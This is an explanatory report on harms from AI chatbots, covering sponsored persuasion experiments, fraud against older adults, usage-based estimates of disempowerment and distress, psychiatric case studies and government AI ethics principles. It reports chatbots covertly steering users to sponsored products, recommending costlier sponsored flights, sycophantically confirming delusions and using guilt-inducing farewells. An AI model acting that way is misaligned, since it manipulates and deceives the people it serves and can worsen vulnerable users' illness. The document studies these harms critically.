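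The audit covered the placement of ads but not the content of the answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users cannot tell whether training has biased the answers towards a product. This is not evidence that OpenAI has done so, but it means users must take the promise of independent answers largely on trust.

### When the answer does the selling

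Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot promotes products in its replies. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of real Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. They secretly labelled a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

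| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

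The accuracy column shows what share of the books each participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Most participants noticed no bias, which counted as a score of zero. Those who noticed the persuasive chatbot's bias usually identified the right books.

Persuasion greatly increased sales of sponsored books, while their position in the list made little difference. The warning and labels lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The covert chatbot, which hid its persuasion, sold fewer sponsored books than the open one but still far more than the search page.

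After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and people in the persuasion groups were about as likely to keep it as anyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in those groups, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. The stakes were low, and the sponsored books were probably no worse than the rest because they were selected at random. A person would lose much more if a chatbot steered them towards an unsuitable loan.

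OpenAI's first ads sat below the answer and did not resemble the persuasive chatbot, but a newer format comes closer. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* a test of Sponsored Agents that people can chat with after clicking an ad. Users choose to start these conversations and can know that a business is behind them, but Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that knowing this may offer little protection.

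Models can also favour a sponsor when doing so plainly costs the user money. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models, gently nudged by the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. It repeated the test on 12 models with similar results, then found that models recommended the sponsored option far less often when the user briefly asked for a comparison table. Shoppers who suspect a bias can use this request, but many don't suspect one. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which people often failed to recognise personalised ads inside chatbot replies and sometimes preferred the replies that did not disclose them.

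### Fraud against older adults

Criminals use chatbots to write deceptive messages and to pose as people on social media and dating apps, where one chatbot can keep up many affectionate conversations at once. Think Global Health reports that a third of older adults are lonely and a quarter are socially isolated, which is much of the reason such conversations appeal to them. Natalie Ebner, who studies elder fraud at the University of Florida, told the publication that older adults are more likely than younger ones to assume that others are telling the truth.

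It is harder to establish how often this fraud succeeds. Think Global Health describes an experiment by Harvard University and Reuters in which chatbots helped write phishing emails (messages that trick people into revealing personal information) aimed at older people. It calls the emails successful but gives no success rate. It also cites an estimate that 82 per cent of phishing emails use AI to get past security software, but this doesn't measure how many people the emails deceive. The FBI has warned of a record rise in cyberattacks on older adults, which could happen even if each attempt were no more convincing than before. AI may do much of its damage by lowering the cost of each attempt, which lets criminals approach more people. At the same success rate, approaching ten times as many people produces ten times as many victims.

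Victims do not always break off contact when they learn they are being deceived. Marti DeLiema, a fraud researcher at the University of Minnesota, says that scammers use shame and secrecy to keep their victims, and that it is nearly impossible to get a victim to end the relationship. One victim of a romance scam knew that the bot did not love them, but explained that it sent a message every morning, while "My children won't even call me once a month." Clara Berridge, who studies technology in elder care at the University of Washington, thinks it is foolhardy to expect older people to understand and manage all these risks themselves. She argues that protecting them also means making sure they have company.

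## How common the harms are, and whether chatbots cause them

The chat logs of 19 harmed users and experiments designed to provoke bad replies help explain how harm arises, but they show little about how often it occurs. Estimating the frequency requires a sample of ordinary conversations, which usually only the companies have. Anthropic and OpenAI have published estimates for their own chatbots. The percentages are small but apply to very large numbers of people, and most of the estimates measure warning signs rather than actual harm.

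### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contain

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers worked mainly from summaries.

They were looking for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values. The idea is broader than manipulation, since people can hand over a decision without the chatbot doing anything to obtain it. The researchers rated each conversation, from none to severe, for three kinds of potential:

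- **Reality distortion potential.** The chatbot could lead the user to believe something false. In severe cases it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or makes up information.
- **Value judgement distortion potential.** The user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, for instance whether a partner's behaviour is acceptable.
- **Action distortion potential.** The user leaves personal decisions or messages to the chatbot, and may send a break-up text exactly as it wrote it.

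Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

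The rates depend heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health. For software development, which accounted for roughly 40 per cent of all conversations, the rate was below 1 per cent. An overall average therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly talks to Claude about their marriage.

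### Why potential is not the same as harm

Sharma and colleagues compare a chatbot to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The doctor could therefore override what the patient wants, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves. A transcript rarely shows a user's values or what they did afterwards. For example, someone who asks Claude for a break-up message may have decided to break up weeks ago and be too upset to write it.

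Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048 per cent), and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In about 270 others (0.018 per cent), users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that went against their values. Many of them had sent messages the chatbot drafted and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers regard these figures as minimums, because people who regret following advice seldom return to tell the chatbot.

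The ratings are imprecise. On a sample that people also rated, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ones. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated moderate conversations as severe would still pass. The results also apply only to Claude, and companion apps attract different users and behave differently.

### Ratings and the rise during 2025

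The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief also scored above average, but those with signs of regrettable actions scored well below it. One would expect this pattern if people cannot mark down a harm they have not noticed. However, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

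Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. So the reward model did not favour disempowering replies, as users seemed to, but it did little to counteract that preference.

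Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase took several months, so the new models alone cannot explain it. People also talked more about personal topics, but this doesn't fully explain the increase either, because the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings. People may also have rated fewer technical conversations as models made fewer plain mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

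### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the estimates below for both people and messages. The last column adds what they would mean for a chatbot with a billion weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
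| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, while the figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

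ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the estimates, so a share of 0.15 per cent, or one user in 667, is about 1.2 million people a week. The total over a year could be much larger or only slightly larger, depending on how often the same people return in the same state.

These are counts of people in distress, not of people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of those who mention a suicide plan probably had one before they used ChatGPT, and some may get help because a reply directs them to a crisis line. To judge whether 0.15 per cent is high, researchers would need the rate among similar people who do not use chatbots.

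OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65 to 80 per cent, but it does not give the rate before or after, so it is unclear how many of these users received a bad reply. A 70 per cent reduction could be a fall from 10 per cent to 3 or from 1 per cent to 0.3, which is a large difference when millions of people are in distress. The standard for judging replies is also open to dispute, since the clinicians who judged them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

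### Why most alarms would be false

A company that wants to protect people in a crisis first has to find them. Suppose that 0.07 per cent of users are affected, and that the company has a detector that flags 90 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99 per cent of the other users (its specificity).

Among a million users, 700 are affected. The detector flags 630 of them, but it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,300 unaffected users, which is 9,993 people. Only about 6 per cent of its 10,623 alarms are therefore correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the specificity would have to rise from 99 per cent to about 99.94 per cent.

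A second, equally accurate detector that examined only the flagged users would keep 567 of the affected ones and about 100 of the others, so 85 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, 133 affected people would be missed instead of 70. These figures assume that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a novelist's chapter about a paranoid narrator could fool both.

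The harm from false alarms depends on how the company responds to them. With a billion users, the single detector would raise about 10 million false alarms a week. Showing those users a helpline number, or moving them to a more cautious model, would annoy some but do little damage. Calling the police or a teenager's parents would be indefensible if 94 per cent of the alarms were wrong.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common a problem is. The detector in the example flags 1.06 per cent of users, about 15 times the true share. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. Its announcement gives no error rates, so its estimate of 0.07 per cent could be too high because of false alarms or too low because of missed cases.

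### Evidence from psychiatric records

Hospital records avoid some of these problems because they contain clinicians' judgements about real patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Olsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and for 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and in 38 cases the researchers judged that a chatbot might have done harm. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for instance to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness.

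The 38 cases cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because the clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and would have missed patients who never mentioned them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". Mentions of harmful use rose over time, but he thinks that was partly because staff had become more aware of the technology.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a larger search by Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. Among 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, they found 28 (0.013 per cent) whose psychosis they linked to chatbot use. The Danish figure for delusions alone is similar, at 0.02 per cent. Both figures are percentages of psychiatric patients, not of chatbot users.

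In 64 per cent of the Vanderbilt cases, or about 18 patients, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms. In 21 per cent, or about six, the delusion was about the chatbot. The chatbot rarely seemed to have caused new symptoms. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI, although their records contained no evidence that they had used it.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers link this to the model's sycophancy. The timing is suggestive, but chatbot use was also growing quickly, so later cases would have outnumbered earlier ones even if every model had been equally safe. The study also covers only one medical centre, and its system for classifying cases has not been clinically validated.

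### Surveys of mood and psychosis risk

Surveys reach people who never see a psychiatrist. Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. They used a screening questionnaire to identify people with symptoms that can precede psychosis, although a high score is not a diagnosis. Those at elevated risk were no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot. Among people who had tried one, those at elevated risk were more likely to use one several times a day (22 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the others) and to regard it as a therapist (46 per cent, compared with 22 per cent).

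The elevated-risk group also more often reported exchanges that resembled delusions. For example, 17 per cent agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3 per cent of the low-risk group. Part of this difference may come from the questions, since someone who feels persecuted is likely to agree with statements about persecution, whatever technology they mention.

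*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people. One in ten used AI at least daily, and their odds of at least moderate depression were about 30 per cent higher than other people's, after adjustment for age, income and similar factors. The average difference in depression scores was small, about one point on a 27-point scale. The difference was no larger for people who used AI several times a day than for those who used it once a day, which is weak evidence against the idea that more use simply causes more depression. Personal use was associated with depression, but use for work or school was not.

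Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit equally well with AI use causing depression, depression leading to AI use, or neither. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students that linked dependence on chatbots to depression, and that finding is open to the same three explanations. Participants answered each survey only once, so neither survey can establish whether AI use or depression came first.

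### Four explanations

When a heavy chatbot user becomes psychotic, the chatbot may have caused the illness, worsened it, attracted someone who was already ill, or only supplied the content of the delusions. Real cases are usually hard to classify. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and hallucinations of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and implied that she had supernatural powers. Infection, lack of sleep and the chatbot could each have contributed, and the messages could have been an early symptom as well as a cause.

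The least supported claim is that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Eugene Torres may be one such person, but the Vanderbilt researchers seldom found this pattern. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the existing reports cannot prove that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

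The claim that chatbots worsen existing psychosis has better support. Most of the Vanderbilt cases fit it, and there is a plausible mechanism. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at the start of a psychosis have confusing experiences and want to understand them. If a chatbot confirms their first guess, they may accept an explanation they might otherwise have doubted. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, likewise propose that delusional thinking arises from a user's vulnerability combined with a chatbot's sycophancy and errors.

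Buck and Maheux found that people at risk of psychosis were especially likely to use chatbots for emotional support, as one would expect if illness attracts people to chatbots. But a chatbot can also worsen the symptoms that led someone to use it. A student who feels watched may ask a chatbot about it because friends have become impatient, and then grow more certain of being watched because the chatbot agrees. Evidence that symptoms came first would therefore not rule out that the chatbot made them worse.

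People have long had delusions about technology. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 work about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires connected to the bed. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI without any recorded use of it are probably recent examples. If chatbots supplied only the content of delusions, a safer chatbot would change what patients believed but not how ill they became.

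### The sceptics' case

Chatbots have so many users that some will certainly fall ill by coincidence while using them. If one person in 5,000 had a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, a billion users would have 200,000 such episodes a year. Many of these people would have used a chatbot heavily while they were becoming ill, and their logs would contain many delusional messages and replies agreeing with them. Journalists could find hundreds of these cases even if chatbots had no effect. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of such media reports, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had contributed, and it urges caution about accounts that depend on what journalists and families inferred.

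Sceptics can add that 28 cases among more than 215,000 psychiatric patients is very few after three years of rapid growth in chatbot use. None of these clinical studies and surveys shows that psychosis or suicide has become more common in the population. If chatbots were a major cause of either, one might expect an increase by now.

Chatbots can also reduce symptoms. Moore and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a generative AI chatbot and improved significantly compared with people on a waiting list. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* cites further studies in which chatbots helped people with common mental illnesses, but notes that information about their safety is limited. Many people who need psychotherapy cannot get it, and their alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. Frightening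 them away from chatbots could therefore do more harm than the rare cases in which chatbots hurt someone.

This is a serious argument, and it should rule out any claim that chatbots are generally bad for mental health. But the trials are less reassuring about the products most people use. The chatbot in the waiting-list trial ran on a model trained to discuss mental health, unlike a general assistant or a companion app. A waiting list is also an easy comparison, since people on it get nothing. Østergaard says he is "not impressed by the trials conducted so far". Sharma and colleagues cite another trial of repeated conversations with AI that, like Kirk and colleagues' four-week study, found no discernible lasting benefit to well-being. Even a purpose-built chatbot can give bad advice. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States found that its chatbot Tessa had encouraged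 strategies for losing weight.

A trial can also find a good average result and miss rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed seven users in 10,000, a trial with 200 users would most likely include none of them. The argument from coincidence explains why tragic cases exist, but it does not account for replies that confirm a user's delusion, and it is a weak objection to the claim that such replies make an existing illness worse. On the present evidence, chatbots probably worsen delusions in a small share of people who are already ill or becoming ill, and may occasionally do more than that.

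### Studies that could separate the explanations

Researchers need more than case reports to establish whether chatbots cause these harms. A cohort study, which follows the same people for years, could record whether each person's symptoms began before or after their chatbot use increased. Some doubt would remain, because the earliest signs of psychosis are subtle and could lead someone to a chatbot months before any questionnaire detected them. Researchers could also compare hospital admissions before and after a company changes its model, if the change reaches some places earlier than others.

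A randomised trial would show most clearly whether chatbots cause these harms. Perlis and colleagues suggest an approach similar to trials in which people gave up social media for a while, which found very small benefits. It would be unethical to assign people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot that might make them ill, but researchers could let everyone keep their usual chatbot and add stronger safeguards for a random half. If chatbots contribute to the harms and the safeguards work, that half should fare better than the other.

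| Explanation | Expected result in the group with stronger safeguards |
|---|---|
| Chatbots cause illness | Fewer people become ill |
| Chatbots worsen illness | As many people become ill, but their episodes are milder or shorter |
| Illness attracts people to chatbots | No difference in illness |
| Chatbots only supply content | No difference in illness, but perhaps fewer delusions about AI |

The trial would have to be very large if it enrolled ordinary users. Suppose 0.07 per cent of them would have a crisis during the study without the safeguards, and the safeguards prevent a fifth of these crises. Researchers would need about 500,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If they counted crises with the detector from the earlier example, false alarms would raise this to more than 10 million. Only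 the largest chatbot companies have that many users, and they would need outside medical records to confirm what happened to the users.

A trial among patients whom clinicians already consider at high risk could be far smaller. If a fifth of them would normally get worse and the safeguards prevented a fifth of those cases, the trial would need about 1,450 people in each group. Several hospitals together could recruit that many, although the result would apply only to people already at risk.

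## What governments' ethical principles ask of developers

Governments wrote many of their ethical principles for AI before researchers had much evidence about chatbots, and some before ChatGPT existed. Since 2023, governments have also collected voluntary public commitments from companies. Neither the principles nor the commitments carry legal penalties of their own, but they differ a good deal in whom they address and whether they cover manipulation.

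### Autonomy and manipulation in the main texts

In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Under it, anyone who develops or operates AI should respect values that include the "autonomy of individuals", guard against misuse, even when it is unintentional, and keep their systems safe in any use they can foresee. Developers can easily foresee that a teenager will treat a homework assistant as a therapist. But the OECD did not mention manipulation or children in 2019, and it did not add them in 2024, when it revised the text partly because of generative AI. In *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse the principles, including the European Union.

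The EU's own principles are more direct. The European Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Under the group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, AI systems "should not unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". The word "unjustifiably" implies that some manipulation might be justified. In 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a checklist for developers. One question is whether a system that simulates social interaction could create attachment, encourage addictive behaviour or manipulate its users. In 2025 researchers audited companion apps for manipulative farewells.

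The most detailed text on chatbots is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the UN agency's member states adopted in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. It asks governments to study whether AI contributes to depression, isolation and addiction, and to write guidelines on people's interactions with robots, including companion robots and chatbots. It also warns that AI could "manipulate and abuse human cognitive biases". It says users should be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine, refuse to deal with it, and ask for a person instead. The text assigns these tasks to governments and applies its general values and principles to developers, so a company could endorse all of it and still leave the provisions on chatbots to governments.

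National principles vary just as much. Australia's AI Ethics Principles (2019) list "deception" and "unfair manipulation" as threats to autonomy. In October 2025, Australia's National AI Centre added guidance on adopting AI, whose six practices include deciding who is accountable, testing and monitoring systems, and maintaining human control. The UK's five principles (2023) cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, but not autonomy, and they guide regulators more than companies. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, calls for AI to be "human-centric", and India's guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "People first". Both phrases are too vague to determine how strictly companion apps should be limited.

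### Promises by companies

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made commitments to the White House, and others joined later. They promised to test their models before release and, in very general terms, to work on "protecting children". The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the commitments were separate from that order.

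The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published its Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The code's examples of risks to individuals are mainly bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping with biological weapons, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

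In the newest promise, the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, signatories agree to work towards a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, and developers agree to disclose "known risks". The text concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, and does not specifically address manipulation or minors. However, a company that found its model to be manipulative might still have to disclose this as a known risk. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including the UK, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. An earlier version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), listed six governments and ten companies and described the text as open to new endorsements. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026)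 reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

None of these promises binds the makers of the specialist companion apps that have caused much of the concern. The companies behind Replika and Character.AI, for instance, did not sign the White House, Seoul or Paris commitments.

Governments have addressed children separately. In May 2026 the G7 countries and the EU agreed principles for protecting minors online. According to MLex's *G7 countries agree common approach to online safety rules* (2026), the principles require services to build in safety and effective age checks, and include a pledge to address risks from chatbots. The G7 leaders followed in June with their *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), asking companies for services that are safe by design, suitable for the user's age and protective of privacy. Five other countries, including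 India and Brazil, supported the call.

| Text | Addressed to | On autonomy, manipulation and vulnerable people | Follow-up and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) | Governments, developers and operators | Autonomy; nothing on manipulation or children | Revised in 2024; the OECD reviews how countries apply them |
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | Developers, operators and users | Forbid unjustified manipulation; extra attention to vulnerable people | Self-assessment; EU law now covers part of the same ground |
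| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Mainly governments | Manipulation, companion chatbots, children and older people | Governments report on progress |
| Australia's principles (2019) | Businesses and government bodies | Autonomy and unfair manipulation | Voluntary; adoption guidance added in 2025 |
| UK's five principles (2023) | Regulators | Safety and fairness; no principle of autonomy | Regulators use their existing powers |
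| Singapore's framework (2019) | Organisations that use AI | "Human-centric" AI | Voluntary; extended to generative AI in 2024 |
| India's guidelines (2025) | Industry and government | "People first" | Voluntary, alongside existing laws |
| White House commitments (2023) | Companies that signed | Protecting children, in general terms | No body monitors them |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Developers of advanced AI | Mainly bias and privacy | Companies can publish reports through the OECD |
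| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies that signed | Severe risks only | Companies publish their own safety frameworks |
| G7 call on minors (2026) | Online services and governments | Safety, privacy and age-appropriate design | A political appeal |
| Paris Call (2026) | Governments and companies that signed | Nothing specific | Open to new signatories in November 2026 |

A breach has much the same result in every row of the table. The developer may face criticism, and a government may have to explain itself to other governments. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments that countries should do their best to honour. According to the Polish National Commission for UNESCO, UNESCO's text does not bind member states, but they must report regularly on how they apply it. A company that breaks a public promise may violate consumer law, but a promise as vague as "protecting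 children" would be hard to enforce that way.

### From a principle to a release decision

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a general-purpose chatbot at one in the morning that her friends have dropped her and that it is the only one who understands. The chatbot's developer accepts the expert group's principle that AI should not unjustifiably manipulate people. Engineers cannot program that principle directly, so the company has to decide what it means in her case.

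It might decide that respecting her autonomy means helping her to think about her situation and leaving her free to stop talking. It could then write four rules for the chatbot:

- When she says goodbye, let her go, without guilt, claims of hurt or hints at something she will miss.
- Do not claim to love her or to understand her better than people can.
- Take her distress seriously, but do not agree that everyone hates her on the evidence of one quarrel.
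- If she mentions harming herself, urge her openly to contact someone she trusts or a crisis line, and explain why.

These rules already involve judgement. A different team could reasonably allow the chatbot to sound affectionate, since warmth may help her accept advice. The rules can also conflict. If she mentions a box of pills and then says goodbye, the goodbye rule requires the chatbot to let her go, while the self-harm rule requires it to keep trying. The "one more thing" reply that kept people chatting in the companion-app experiments might save her life. The company could make an exception for signs of danger, provided that the chatbot gives its real reason for asking her to stay, so that it persuades her rather than manipulates her.

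The company next needs to test the chatbot, for example by simulating 1,000 conversations with distressed teenagers, some of them hundreds of messages long, and counting how often it breaks a rule. If the test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). With a million such conversations a week, that would allow up to 3,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. The result would still hold only if the simulated teenagers wrote like real ones and the raters recognised failures. Even the clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI often disagreed about which replies were failures.

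Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model. A new version might press users to stay in 0.5 per cent of conversations, down from 2 per cent, but miss signs of self-harm in 1.2 per cent, up from 1 per cent. In 100,000 conversations with teenagers, it would press the user to stay in 1,500 fewer and fail to offer help in a crisis in 200 more. Most people would refuse to release it. If it missed only 10 more cases, people might disagree about releasing it, and the principle of autonomy gives no way to weigh the two harms against each other. Delay also does harm, because the old version continues to press users to stay.

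A company can at least set its limits before it sees the results and publish those limits, so that outsiders can check whether it kept to them. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to do this for severe risks. The same method would work for manipulative replies to teenagers, but none of the principles requires it.

### When the principles conflict

UNESCO acknowledges that its principles may conflict in practice. It asks that each situation be assessed and that any limit on human rights be lawful, necessary and proportionate. This is sensible guidance on how to deliberate, but developers still have to decide what to do.

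Autonomy and protection conflict most sharply over whether to tell someone else. The 15-year-old may have confided in the chatbot because she thought nobody would find out. If the company alerts her parents, it may prevent a suicide, but it may also expose her to the people she is afraid of, or teach her to say nothing next time. Her age makes intervention easier to justify than it would be for an adult, but a 15-year-old still has some claim to decide whom she confides in. A fair compromise would be to tell her at the outset when the company might contact someone, and to make contact only when the signs of danger are serious and well supported, which would rule out relying on a detector that is wrong nine times out of ten.

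Autonomy carries more weight when the user is an adult. UNESCO wants to protect older and ill people, but it also lets individuals decide what a good quality of life is, as long as nobody's rights suffer. A lonely widower who enjoys his companion chatbot can cite that freedom if someone tries to take the chatbot away for his protection. Protecting him is easier to reconcile with his autonomy if it means removing manipulative tricks, such as making him feel guilty for saying goodbye, while letting him keep the chatbot.

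Protecting children conflicts with privacy because a chatbot can treat a child differently only if it has some idea which users are children. Asking for a date of birth costs little, but users can easily enter a false one. Checking identity documents works better, but it collects sensitive data from adults as well and shuts out people without documents. A company can also estimate age from what people write and when, but this requires analysing everyone's private conversations.

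Estimates of users' ages will make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a service has a million users, a tenth of whom are under 18, and its software recognises 90 per cent of the minors but mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors. The service would treat 10,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors. If those adults had to upload a passport to regain normal access, they would lose some privacy for the sake of protecting children.

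The G7 leaders ask for services that suit a user's age and preserve privacy, without ranking the two. Technology can ease the conflict between checking ages and protecting privacy. An outside service could check a user's document and tell the chatbot company only that the user is over 18, without revealing their name, though users would still have to trust the outside service. Giving everyone some of the protections is simpler. No adult needs a chatbot that pressures them to stay, so a company can ban such replies without checking anyone's age and reserve age checks for features acceptable only for adults, such as sexual roleplay.

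### The case against principles

In *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), the media scholar Luke Munn calls AI principles meaningless because people disagree about what the terms mean, isolated because ethics gets little attention in the industry or its training, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. Munn also considers principles a dangerous distraction, because they use up money and effort that could go into more effective work, such as auditing systems.

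AI principles are vague, but their greater weakness is that nobody has the authority to settle what they mean. People manage to live by laws that use vague terms, such as "reasonable care", but courts decide what those terms mean in particular cases, and later courts build on their decisions. Nobody has that authority over "unjustifiably manipulate", so if a company decides that a clinging farewell is harmless fun, nobody can overrule it under the principle. The expert group never expected the EU's ethics guidelines to settle such questions alone, and warned in them that a code "can never function as a substitute for ethical reasoning itself".

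In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compares AI principles to similar ones in medical ethics, such as respect for autonomy and avoiding harm, which doctors have used with some success. He argues that medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe their patients a duty of loyalty. They have a long professional history with settled norms. They have tested ways of turning principles into practice, and they answer to courts and professional bodies.

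A psychotherapist who made the teenager feel guilty for ending treatment could lose their licence. A product manager who approved the same tactic in a companion app would owe her no comparable duty, and might be praised for keeping users longer. Medicine may also have begun without these institutions, and AI developers may be able to build them, but that would not contradict Mittelstadt's point that principles are not enough without them.

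Principles might also do harm by delaying laws. Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) and argued that companies' own codes can give lawmakers the impression that binding rules are unnecessary. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, complained in 2019 that the group had softened its "red lines", which AI must never cross, into "critical concerns", and he called the result ethics washing. During the June 2026 summit, the G7 Research Group observed that the AI executives due to meet the leaders on the last day would rather avoid binding rules.

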